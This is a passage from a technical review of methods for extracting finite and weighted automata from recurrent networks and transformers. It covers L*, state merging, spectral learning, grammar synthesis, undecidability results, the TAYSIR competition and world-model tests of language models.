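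Weiss and colleagues measured the effect on 40 networks that had failed to learn their targets, which were DFAs with ten states over ten symbols. The networks classified only 74% to 79% of their test strings correctly. The table shows how the automata changed when L* ran for longer. They again measured fidelity on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

| Network, state size | After 50 seconds: states, fidelity | After 1,000 seconds: states, fidelity |
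|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 | 116, 85% | 810, 90% |
| LSTM, 100 | 113, 77% | 728, 82% |
| GRU, 50 | 132, 86% | 830, 89% |
| GRU, 100 | 141, 76% | 780, 81% |

Running the extraction for twenty times as long made the automata five to seven times as large but raised their fidelity by only three to five percentage points. An automaton with 800 states that is wrong about one string in ten is unreliable and too large to read.

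The search for counterexamples took little of the running time. An equivalence query took less than 1.5 seconds on average, while L* spent at least 314 seconds of every 1,000-second run working on a single hypothesis. The partition also hardly changed, ending with about 1,030 cells when the first split alone can create 1,024. The automata built from these partitions had a fidelity of only 61% to 70%, so the program returns L*'s last hypothesis instead when time runs out.

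L* queries many more strings after a long counterexample than after a short one, so it is likely to encounter more of the network's irregularities. The program therefore returns the shortest counterexample it has found. Weiss and colleagues also suggest replacing L* with a more efficient learner such as TTT.

Changing the learner has another advantage, according to Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), who compared L* with Kearns and Vazirani's discrimination-tree algorithm. L* reaches its final model in fewer rounds, while the other algorithm needs about as many rounds as the automaton has states. This slower growth is useful when no finite automaton can describe the network, because the user can stop at an early hypothesis that is still readable.

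### Merging states that have similar vectors

State merging offers a way to use the network's vectors without equivalence queries. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, run the network on a new set of strings and build a prefix tree that stores the network's verdict and state vector for each prefix. The program merges two states if they meet two conditions:

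- the network gives both prefixes the same verdict;
- the cosine similarity of their vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the user chooses.

Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. It is 1 if they do and 0 if they are at right angles. After merging, a standard algorithm minimises the automaton.

The first condition is weaker than the test in RPNI, which also checks what a merge implies for longer strings. In the earlier example, RPNI did not merge b with ε because the resulting automaton would have accepted bb. The first condition would allow this merge because b and ε are both accepted, so only the vectors can prevent it.

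Merrill and Tsilivis explain why the vectors can do this in an Elman network. Each value in its state vector is an output of the tanh function, so it lies between −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, these values tend to move towards −1 or 1. If every value were exactly −1 or 1, the network would have finitely many states and would itself be a DFA. Two such vectors of length 100 that differ in one position have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the threshold of 0.99 that Merrill and Tsilivis used (κ = 0.01) would merge only identical vectors. Real values are not exactly −1 or 1, but Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the argument still works if the values are close enough.

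The tests used Elman networks with 100-dimensional states, trained on the seven Tomita grammars. With a tree built from 300 strings of ten symbols each, the method found the correct DFA for the first six grammars in all five runs. For the seventh, it found the correct DFA in three of five runs, with an average fidelity of 99.6%. K-means clustering also recovered the first six languages, but its fidelity on the seventh was only 57%. Extraction used far less data than training the networks, which took 100,000 much longer strings.

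On the language that consists of repetitions of ab, a threshold of κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A stricter threshold left many redundant states, but minimising the automaton removed them. Merging too little is therefore safer than merging too much, provided that the tree contains enough strings.

The networks reached perfect accuracy on their validation strings after one or two passes through the training data, but further training made extraction easier. Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after two passes and after 20, on the language in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of three. Its accuracy was perfect both times, but recovering the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20 passes. For the first six grammars, the number of states left after merging also tended to fall as training continued. Merrill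 and Tsilivis suggest that training brings vectors that represent the same state closer together, possibly because the weights grow.

This result also shows that merging by vectors may yield different automata for two networks that accept exactly the same strings, if their vectors are arranged differently. A learner that uses only verdicts would receive the same answers from both networks and return the same automaton.

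Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks that take real numbers as input, which makes the alphabet infinite. Each transition of their automata carries an interval instead of a symbol. They adapted the Tomita grammars to real numbers. One of the new languages, for example, excludes sequences with three negative numbers in a row. Their automata had at most four states each and had 100% fidelity to the networks on all seven original languages and all seven new ones.

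The user has to divide the possible inputs into classes before extraction begins. If the division is too coarse, two sequences that the network treats differently may follow the same path through the tree, so the method can't represent the difference. The new languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so a suitable division was easy to find. For a network that reads sensor data or word vectors, the user may not know in advance which differences between inputs matter.

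## What if the network outputs probabilities, or computes something no finite automaton can?

The networks in the previous section accepted or rejected each string. Many recurrent networks instead predict the next symbol of a sequence, and so assign every string a probability. A DFA can't represent these probabilities, but an automaton with weights on its transitions can. Other networks do accept or reject strings, but for languages that need unlimited memory, so even the best DFA is only an approximation.

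### Automata that output numbers

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) moves between states as a DFA does. Each state also has a probability for every possible next symbol and for the end of the string, and these add up to 1. The following PDFA generates strings without "bb":

| State | a | b | End of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/2, to start | 1/4, to after-b | 1/4 |
| after-b | 1/2, to start | 0 | 1/2 |

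The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path. For ba, this is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/32.

A weighted automaton is more general. It may have several transitions from a state on the same symbol, and its weights may be any real numbers, even negative ones. To find the value of a string, we multiply the weights along each possible path and add up the results. Matrices do this in one formula:

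f(x₁x₂…xₘ) = α × M(x₁) × M(x₂) × … × M(xₘ) × ω.

The row α contains the initial weight of each state and the column ω its final weight. The matrix M(x) contains the weights of all transitions on the symbol x. DeepDFA, described earlier, updates its state in the same way, but its matrices contain probabilities.

### Recovering a weighted automaton from its values

L* arranges verdicts in a table of prefixes and suffixes. The Hankel matrix of a function f is the infinite table of the same kind whose cell for prefix u and suffix v contains the number f(uv). Here is part of it for the PDFA above:

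| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix b | Relation to other rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| b | 1/8 | 0 | |
| a | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 × row ε |
| ba | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/8 × row ε |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest DFA has one state for each different row. The minimum size of a weighted automaton depends instead on the rank, the fewest rows from which scaling and adding can produce all the others. Here the rank is two. A theorem from the 1970s states that a function has a weighted automaton if and only if its Hankel matrix has finite rank, and that the smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank.

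The last column of the table also gives the transitions. Let the rows ε and b be the two states. From ε, the symbol a leads back to ε with weight 1/2, and b leads to the state b with weight 1. From b, the symbol a leads to ε with weight 1/8, and there is no transition on b. The final weights, 1/4 for ε and 1/8 for b, are the entries for the suffix ε. With an initial weight of 1 for ε and 0 for b, the string ba gets the correct value, 1 × 1/8 × 1/4 = 1/32.

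The recovered weights differ from the original ones. The transition on b now has weight 1 instead of 1/4, and smaller weights further along the path compensate. The values of the strings determine the number of states but not the weights, so we can't read a recovered weight as a probability.

The general method takes a finite block H of the matrix and, for each symbol x, a second block H(x) with the entries f(uxv). It factorises H into P × S, where P has as many columns as the rank and S as many rows. Then

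M(x) = P⁺ × H(x) × S⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that aren't square. The initial weights are the row of ε times S⁺, and the final weights are P⁺ times the column of ε. In the example, P is the identity matrix and S is H. The recovery is exact if H has the same rank as the whole matrix and its prefixes include all their own prefixes.

A network's values only roughly match those of a small automaton, so the rank of H is usually much too high. The spectral method therefore uses a singular value decomposition to split H into components of decreasing size, and keeps only the r largest. The user chooses r, which becomes the number of states in the automaton.

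### Spectral extraction from black-box networks

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, fill the blocks without using the network's state vectors or training data. They draw random strings, collect their prefixes and suffixes, and query the network for the probability of every combination. With 800 prefixes, 800 suffixes and four symbols, the blocks have 3.2 million cells in total.

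They tested GRU networks trained on 48 artificial datasets from the PAutomaC competition and on two real ones, the spelling of English verbs and fuel-consumption signals from trucks. They used the competition's test strings to measure how well each model fitted the distribution that generated the data. The automaton did nearly as well as the network on all but two of the artificial datasets.

In this report's terms, that is a comparison of accuracy. A ranking score called NDCG₅ is closer to fidelity. It compares the probability the network assigns to the automaton's five most likely next symbols with the probability it assigns to its own top five. A perfect score is 1. With the best settings tested, the automata scored above 0.9 on more than half of the artificial datasets but below 0.8 on at least eleven. An automaton can fit the data as well as the network does and still disagree with it.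 On problem 21, one of the low-scoring datasets, an automaton with twelve states fitted the data slightly better than the network did, but the best ranking score of any automaton tested was 0.54.

The twelve-state automaton also gave negative "probabilities" to 37% of the test strings. The spectral method does not prevent this, and Ayache and colleagues treat such values as zero. They concede that weighted automata become hard to read as the number of states grows, because a string can follow many paths at once. They answer that the user can choose a small r and accept a rougher approximation.

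### L* with a tolerance

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract PDFAs, in which every string has a single path. They adapt L* by filling its table with conditional probabilities. The cell for a prefix and a suffix contains the probability of the suffix's last symbol, given all the symbols before it. Probabilities of whole strings wouldn't work, because they are close to zero for all long strings, so those strings would look alike.

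Comparing rows exactly also fails, because a network can make a slightly different prediction after every prefix, and each prefix would then need its own state. Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if their corresponding entries all differ by at most a tolerance t.

This relation isn't transitive. Suppose t is 0.1 and the probability of b is 0.30 after one prefix, 0.38 after a second and 0.46 after a third. The second row matches the other two, but the first and third differ by 0.16. Ordinary L* makes each set of equal rows into a state, but this relation doesn't divide the rows into separate sets. Grouping probabilities into fixed intervals would restore transitivity, but it could separate 0.299 from 0.301.

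Weiss and colleagues instead look for a grouping of the prefixes with two properties. Every two rows in a group must match, and whenever two prefixes share a group, their extensions by the same symbol must share one as well. The algorithm starts with rough groups and splits them in three rounds:

1. It splits groups whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
2. It splits the results until every two rows in a group match. This may undo the first property.
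3. It repeats the first kind of split. This can't undo the second property, since any part of a group of matching rows also consists of matching rows.

Several groupings may have both properties, so the result, unlike a minimal DFA, is not always unique. In the example above, the second prefix can join either the first or the third.

To answer equivalence queries, the program samples strings from both models and compares their predictions after every prefix. If it runs out of time, it still returns an automaton whose predictions are within t of the network's for every prefix in the table. But the tolerance applies to one symbol at a time, and errors compound over a string. If the network gives each symbol of a twenty-symbol string a probability of 0.6 and the automaton gives each 0.5, their probabilities for the whole string differ by a factor of about 38.

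The experiments used LSTMs. The table shows each extracted model's size and how often its most likely next symbol differed from the network's. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols alone, and its size is the number of entries in its table. SPiCe was a sequence prediction competition.

| Network trained on | L* with tolerance | Spectral method | n-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
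| a PDFA with nine states | 0%, 9 states | 0%, 80 states | 12.9%, 63 entries |
| SPiCe 2, artificial data | 8.0%, 962 states | 26.3%, 7 states | 27.8%, 1,111 entries |
| SPiCe 4, English verbs | 30.1%, 4,999 states | 45.3%, 450 states | 9.9%, 186,601 entries |

The adapted L* recovered the exact structure of the nine-state PDFA and of two others like it. Predicting these PDFAs requires remembering something about the whole string, which n-grams can't do. On SPiCe data, L* did best on three of the four simplest datasets, but n-grams did best on all six of the others, including the verbs. In those six, the last few symbols seem to determine most of what the network predicts, and a large table captures that better than a few thousand states.

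The result can depend heavily on the tolerance t. On SPiCe 1, with a tolerance of 0.1, the program accepted a single-state automaton that got 37.6% of the predictions wrong. After Weiss and colleagues halved the tolerance and removed a cut-off for rare strings, the program produced an automaton with 152 states, and the error fell to 9.3%.

### Networks that can count

No choice of weights helps if the network needs unlimited memory to do its task. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, cite a proof that LSTMs can simulate counters even with finite-precision numbers, while GRUs and Elman networks can't. An LSTM's memory values have no upper limit, so it can track nesting depth by adding one to a value at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket. A DFA needs a separate state for each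 depth, so L* returns ever larger automata for such a network, as in the earlier bracket experiment.

Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, treat this series as the data. Suppose the language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and L*'s successive hypotheses accept

- ab;
- ab and aabb;
- ab, aabb and aaabbb.

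Each automaton contains the one before it, with another "ab" inserted between an a and a b. This suggests the rules Z → ab and Z → aZb, which generate the whole language. They form a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves and so describe nesting of any depth.

To find such rules, the program compares each automaton with the next:

1. It follows both automata from their start states and marks the states and transitions that occur only in the larger one. These form the new pattern.
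2. It finds the state where the pattern begins and the state where it ends. If these are the same, the pattern is a loop and can repeat.
3. It looks for the earlier pattern into whose middle the new one has been inserted, and records a rule for that insertion.
4. At the end, it turns the recorded rules into a grammar.

The algorithm provably finds a set of such rules if that set generated the series and no smaller subset could have. A series from a trained network usually contains mistakes, and L* may apply several rules in one step. Wrong patterns seldom repeat, so the program ignores any pattern that appears only once.

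Yellin and Weiss trained small LSTMs on 15 languages, each with 10,000 valid strings. The program produced the right grammar for ten languages, a partly right grammar for one, and a wrong grammar for four. It succeeded on balanced brackets of two and four kinds, and on repetitions of ab followed by the same number of repetitions of cd. All four failures involved a choice between alternatives, at least one of which was more than one symbol long, such as "ab or c". L* may add one alternative before another, so the same rule can leave different patterns in the series.

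A grammar counts as right here if it is the one that generated the training data, so this is a test of accuracy. Yellin and Weiss want the grammar to do better than the network, whose predictions get worse as nesting gets deeper. Their grammar corrects those errors by extending a pattern from shallow strings to all depths, so it misdescribes the network wherever the network fails on deep strings.

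### Nested strings as trees

Another approach assumes a particular kind of nesting from the start. A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item on top. In a visibly pushdown automaton, the input symbol alone determines whether the machine adds an item, removes one or leaves the stack unchanged. Brackets fit this scheme. Muškardin and Burgstaller (2025) point out in *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* that the language of strings with equally many a's before and after a single b doesn't, because a would have to add items before the b and remove them after it.

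If the learner knows which symbols add items to the stack and which remove them, it can learn these machines with the algorithms for DFAs. Muškardin and Burgstaller discard every string whose brackets don't match and label each closing symbol with the opening symbol it closes. In "([])", for example, the third symbol becomes "] closing [". The labelled input contains everything the machine would read from its stack, so RPNI can learn a DFA over the labelled symbols.

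VPL*, which Benoît Barbot and colleagues published in 2021, uses queries and turns each string into a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for the string inside the brackets and one for the matching closing bracket. A closing bracket has a single branch for whatever follows it. A leaf stands for the empty string. A tree automaton works from the leaves upwards and gives each node a state that depends on its symbol and on the states below it. Two states and three rules are enough for balanced brackets:

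- a leaf is "balanced";
- a closing bracket above a "balanced" tree is a "closer";
- an opening bracket is "balanced" if its first branch is "balanced" and its second is a "closer".

The automaton accepts a tree whose root is "balanced" and rejects all combinations not covered by the rules. It needs no stack, since the shape of the tree already shows which brackets match. A version of L* can learn such automata from a table of trees, and the rules translate directly into a grammar.

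Only strings with matching brackets have trees of this form. VPL* may also form other trees while it learns, and it labels them all "reject" without querying the network. Da Silva and Yovine's learner instead reads the symbols of each such tree from top to bottom and left to right to get a string, and queries the network if the string's brackets don't match. If they do match, the string also has a proper tree, so the learner can safely reject the malformed one.

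They first tried 15 visibly pushdown languages. The learner queried 24,228 unbalanced strings, and the targets rejected all of them, so the change did no harm. They then built a target that accepts balanced strings, with or without one extra closing bracket in front. The learner found 1,777 unbalanced strings that this target accepts. All had too many closing brackets, which is how the target departs from balanced brackets.

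The transformer whose tree automaton grew from two states to 53 had no such simple pattern. It accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the learner tried, and these were split almost evenly between too many opening and too many closing brackets. Yet the original VPL* returned the exact two-rule grammar of balanced brackets for the same network. The new learner's grammar, which matched it on the balanced strings tested, had 259 rules, most of them duplicates or unreachable. A visibly pushdown grammar of this kind can't describe unbalanced strings, so they affect only the tree automaton, and anyone who looked only at the grammar would conclude that the network had learned its task perfectly.

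Minimising these grammars is also harder than minimising DFAs. Visibly pushdown languages don't in general have a unique smallest automaton, so the size of a large extracted grammar may be due to the extraction method as much as to the network.

### Alphabets without end

All of these methods need a finite list of symbols, but many networks take real numbers as input. The lattice automata of Slimi and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, label transitions with intervals. Suppose the user has divided the inputs into negative and non-negative numbers, and four recorded sequences begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3. All four then share one first transition, labelled with the interval from 1.4 to 3.39. If the inputs are vectors, each label is a box with one interval per coordinate. A lattice is a set of such labels, ordered by inclusion, in which any collection of labels has a smallest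 label that covers it.

The automaton therefore generalises to any number between those in the recordings. It has no transition for a first input of 5 until a later merge widens the interval, so with too few recordings it may reject sequences that the network accepts. Boxes can also be too large. The smallest box containing the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (0, 1), even if the network treats that point differently.

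The recordings sometimes show that the inputs are divided too coarsely, because two sequences follow the same path but the network classifies them differently. The user then has to try a finer division. Slimi and colleagues found mistakes in their code for merging, minimising and training, so the perfect fidelity scores mentioned earlier replace the results of a workshop paper.

### Can an algorithm check that a network and an automaton agree?

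An efficient algorithm can decide whether two DFAs accept the same language. For nondeterministic automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* points out, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. If one of the two machines is a recurrent network, there may be no algorithm. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that none exists for networks that output probabilities, compute with fractions of unlimited precision, and use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

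The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Earlier work showed how to build a network that simulates any given program step by step, with one unit that stays at 0 until the program halts and then becomes 1. Marzouk and de la Higuera connect this unit to the output of a network whose alphabet has only the symbol *a*. While the unit is 0, the network assigns probability 1/2 to *a* and 1/2 to the end of the string. If the unit becomes 1, the probability of *a* rises to 2/3. They compare this network with a single-state PDFA that always assigns 1/2 to each. The two are equivalent exactly if the program never halts, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

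Therefore, no algorithm can compute the distance between such networks and automata under any distance measure, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent. There is also no algorithm that can always decide whether the network gives at least one string in a DFA's language a value above some threshold. This rules out a general procedure for proving, for example, that a network never gives a string containing "bb" more than a certain probability.

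Marzouk and de la Higuera show that if the network's probabilities are known to add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a chosen tolerance c in the probability they give any string. It checks strings in order until those checked make up at least 1 − c of the total probability in both models. No remaining string can have a probability above c in either model, so the models cannot differ by more than c on any of them. The algorithm always ends, but it may have to check an enormous number of strings. Moreover, whether a ReLU network's probabilities add up to 1 is itself undecidable in general.

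Real networks store their numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they have finitely many states. An algorithm could in principle compare all of them with the automaton, but a vector of 400 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ possible values. Restricting the comparison to short strings doesn't make it easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than c on strings up to a given length. In their proof, the automaton encodes a Boolean formula, and the probability of a string depends on how many of the formula's conditions it satisfies. The network gives all strings of the same length the same probability. The problem is therefore hard even for a network that has no memory and needs only two bits per number.

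## Does the approach carry over to transformers and large language models?

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each symbol into a vector. Each layer updates these vectors by mixing in information from other positions, a step called attention. When a language model processes a new symbol, it can use every earlier position directly instead of relying on a single state passed from one symbol to the next.

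This difference does not affect black-box methods because they need only the network's outputs, so da Silva and Yovine could use one on transformers. Methods that partition the state space need a substitute for the recurrent state.

### A finite machine, but not a small one

In theory, every language model with a limited memory is a finite automaton. Such a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a window of recent tokens with a fixed maximum length. The contents of the window are the state. Each new token, from a user or the model itself, joins the window and may push out the oldest one, so the current window and the new token determine the next window. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) states as a theorem that a language model with a finite window is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and credits Delétang and colleagues with showing this in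 2022. The theorem assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same window. If the model picks tokens at random, the same argument gives a probabilistic automaton.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows. This is an upper bound on the size of the minimal machine, because windows that allow the same continuations can share a state. Even with sharing, a capable model still needs an enormous number of states. Suppose a 20-token question asks which token is at a given position, and the model can answer correctly for any of the 980 positions before the question. Any two windows that differ in their last 980 tokens then get different answers to at least one such question, so they need different states. The minimal machine therefore has at least about 10⁴⁶⁰⁵ states.

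No learner could build such a machine, so the practical question is whether a small automaton can approximate the model on a restricted task with few symbols and a limited range of strings.

The theorem also covers only the model itself, not the systems people build around it. Viriyasuthee proves that an agent working through nested subtasks, each with a limited number of parts, is equivalent to a pushdown automaton. An agent that can rewrite an unlimited external memory can simulate any program.

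### The TAYSIR competition

In spring 2023, the organisers of the TAYSIR competition gave researchers trained networks and asked for simpler models that imitate them. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) lists 21 networks in two tracks. The eleven in the first track accepted or rejected strings, and the ten in the second gave them probabilities. Only one network in each track was a transformer.

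Contestants could submit any kind of model, not just automata. Half of the score depended on how closely a model matched the network, and the other half on memory and computing time. The memory measure worked badly, because even a program that always gave the same answer used about 120 megabytes. On the six tasks where the best models made almost no errors, memory decided the ranking, so the ranking is a poor guide to who found the smallest automaton.

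More than 40 teams registered for the 2023 TAYSIR competition, but only seven submitted a model. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes the winning entry, which used active learning and treated every network as a black box. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry that took the same approach, with random sampling for its equivalence queries. The table shows how many states each team's automata had for four of the networks, and how often the automata disagreed with the network on the competition's test strings.

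| Network | Training data | Winning entry: states, disagreement | Neural-Checker: states, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| transformer | artificial language, 64 symbols | 2, 0% | 2, 0% |
| LSTM | artificial language, 64 symbols | 18, 0.002% | 2, 0.001% |
| LSTM | proteins | about 500, 0.8% | 16,000, 2.2% |
| GRU | proteins | no useful automaton, 32.7% | 1, 32.7% |

The transformer was tiny, with one layer and vectors of 12 numbers, because the organisers had chosen the smallest one that was at least 98% accurate. Neural-Checker needed only 129 membership queries for it, one each for the empty string, the 64 single symbols and 64 strings of two symbols. L* needs the same number to fill a table with two upper prefixes and the single suffix ε. The first hypothesis then passed a PAC test on random strings of 22 symbols.

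A team could get a near-perfect score without finding the network's exact language. On the first LSTM, the two-state automaton disagreed with the network on one test string in 100,000, and the 18-state automaton disagreed on two. Yet when Muškardin and colleagues tested the 18-state automaton more thoroughly, they found many counterexamples, and the hypothesis automaton grew substantially.

The two protein classifiers were trained on the same data, proteins labelled as enzymes or non-enzymes, but an automaton approximated only the LSTM well. For the GRU, neither team improved noticeably on an automaton that rejects every string. The GRU was the better classifier, with 73% accuracy against 60%, so success at the task didn't make a network easier to approximate.

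The other transformer had eight layers and had learned the spelling of English verbs. Muškardin and colleagues sorted its probabilities into 20 intervals to get a finite set of outputs, then learned a Moore machine that outputs an interval. The machine had 1,412 states and a mean squared error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. Mayr and colleagues extracted a PDFA with 218 states and an error of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The organisers' spectral baseline had an error of 2.0 × 10⁻⁷, so the Moore machine's error was only 28% lower despite its many states.

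These errors look small partly because most strings have very low probabilities. For a recurrent network trained on biological sequences, a five-state PDFA had no measurable error on the test strings, but it failed the PAC test, as did every other automaton that Mayr and colleagues submitted in this track.

### Moore machines from small transformers

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, adapted Weiss and colleagues' partition method to transformers. They partition the transformer's final vectors instead of a recurrent state. The transformer computes its output from these vectors in one simple step. Zhang, Wei and Sun had, in the same year, trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracted a DFA from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the DFA's states then correspond to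 regions of the recurrent network's state space, not the transformer's.

A transformer's final vector is still an imperfect substitute for a recurrent network's state vector, which, together with the remaining symbols, determines everything that follows. A transformer doesn't use its final vector when it reads further symbols, so two prefixes may have the same vector but give different outputs after the same continuation. For example, a transformer that computes "no bb" accepts both ε and b, and it could give them the same final vector, even though appending b to each gives b, which it accepts, and bb, which it rejects. No partition of the vectors could then put the two prefixes in different cells.

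Their main experiment avoids this difficulty by training each transformer to output the target automaton's current state after every symbol, so the final vector must contain the state. L* needs only a slight change, storing a state name in each table cell instead of "accept" or "reject". The task is also about as easy as extraction can be, because the empty suffix already distinguishes every pair of states.

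The transformers had one layer and used vectors of 16 numbers. For each of seven regular languages over {0, 1}, Adriaensen and Maene trained three networks on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols and tested them on strings of 100 symbols. The table gives averages for five of these languages, measured on the last ten symbols of each test string.

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Machine's fidelity | Runs that found the target |
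|---|---|---|---|
| only 1's | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| repetitions of 01 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| position on a row of three squares | 95.0% | 95.0% | 3 of 3 |
| begins with 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 3 |
| odd number of 1's | 45.8% | 49.6% | 2 of 3 |

If the extracted machine is the target automaton, its fidelity equals the network's accuracy, because both compare the network with that automaton. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct machine whenever the transformer has learned the language.

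The last row shows that the method can also find the correct machine when the transformer has not learned the language. These networks lost track of whether the number of 1's was odd after about 17 symbols on average, and they were no better than chance by the end of the test strings. Yet two of the three extractions stopped within a quarter of a second and returned the correct two-state machine. The search starts with short strings, on which the networks were right. Someone who saw only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer recognizes the language on strings of any length.

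The method revealed more when Adriaensen and Maene trained the transformers on accepted strings alone. On a test set with both accepted and rejected strings, the networks for "only 1's" had an accuracy of 0% on the last ten symbols. The extracted machine had a fidelity of 100%. It was the target without its dead state, so every string leads to the same state. Gold's theorem implies a risk of this kind of over-generalisation. Sequence accuracy, a common score, can miss such mistakes because it excludes everything after the first symbol that the network marks as invalid.

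### Restricting what a language model can write

A general-purpose language model has no target language, and its alphabet consists of tens of thousands of tokens. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues, 2024) studies language models whose output a program restricts during generation. The program can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescale the others. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, "no" 0.1, and all other tokens together 0.7, allowing only "yes" and "no" changes their probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3. Active learning can then build a PDFA with a small alphabet for the restricted model.

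The zeros cause a problem when the learner compares prefixes, because a prediction after a forbidden token is about text that the restricted model can never produce. Carrasco and colleagues therefore define a new equivalence between prefixes that accounts for zero probabilities, and their automata have no transitions with probability zero. They used the algorithm to study statistical properties of text from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They also had to consider the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because a natural symbol for the automaton may not be a single token for the model.

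An automaton learned in this way describes the model and the restriction together. In the example, it would show that "yes" is twice as likely as "no", but not that the model would probably have written something else without the restriction.

GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an automaton extracted from an unrestricted frontier model.

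### Testing a model against a known automaton

If we already know which DFA a model ought to follow, we can test the model without extracting anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, base such a test on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, which was 1% in their main experiments. They then measure two abilities:

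- Compression: the model should accept the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state of the DFA. The score is the share of pairs for which no sampled continuation was accepted after one prefix but not the other.
- Distinction: the model should separate two prefixes that lead to different states. The test considers the shortest suffixes that are possible after the first prefix but not the second. Recall is the share of the DFA's separating suffixes that also separate the prefixes for the model, and precision is the share of the model's separating suffixes that are correct.

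Checking only whether the next token is valid can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. When two boards differ only in how many discs a column can still take, the suffixes that separate them can be hundreds of moves long.

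The main experiment used transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence consisted of a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The map had 4,580 intersections, and each state of the DFA combines the current intersection and the destination, so the DFA has about 21 million states. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. The probe in the table is a simple classifier trained to predict the current intersection from the network's vectors.

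| Training data | Valid next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 |
| routes with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 |
| random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 |

All three models were nearly perfect by the usual measures, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. But when two different routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, this model accepted the same continuations after both only 10% of the time. The model trained on random walks almost always distinguished different states, but it treated equivalent histories as different in half of all cases.

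The compression score is strict, because a pair fails if any of 30 sampled continuations contains even one token that falls below the threshold after the other prefix. If each continuation had 50 turns and such failures were independent, a failure rate of about 0.05% per turn would halve the score. A low score could therefore reflect occasional errors by a model that otherwise has the right map.

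Vafa and colleagues tested this explanation by reconstructing the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map contained physically impossible streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

Vafa and colleagues also tested how the models handled detours by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk model, which had better scores for compression and distinction, was also more robust. When half of its turns were replaced, 97% of its routes were still valid.

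The same contrast appeared in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When detours replaced 10% of moves, 5% of the first model's games remained valid, compared with 97% of the second's. Random games reach the same state by many unusual routes, which may be why a model trained on them learns more about the underlying automaton.

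Vafa and colleagues also tested eight large language models on seating puzzles with three people, asking whether a new statement was compatible with the earlier ones. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with complete information, but its compression score was only 0.21. The largest Qwen 1.5 model had the best compression score, 0.53, although the paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

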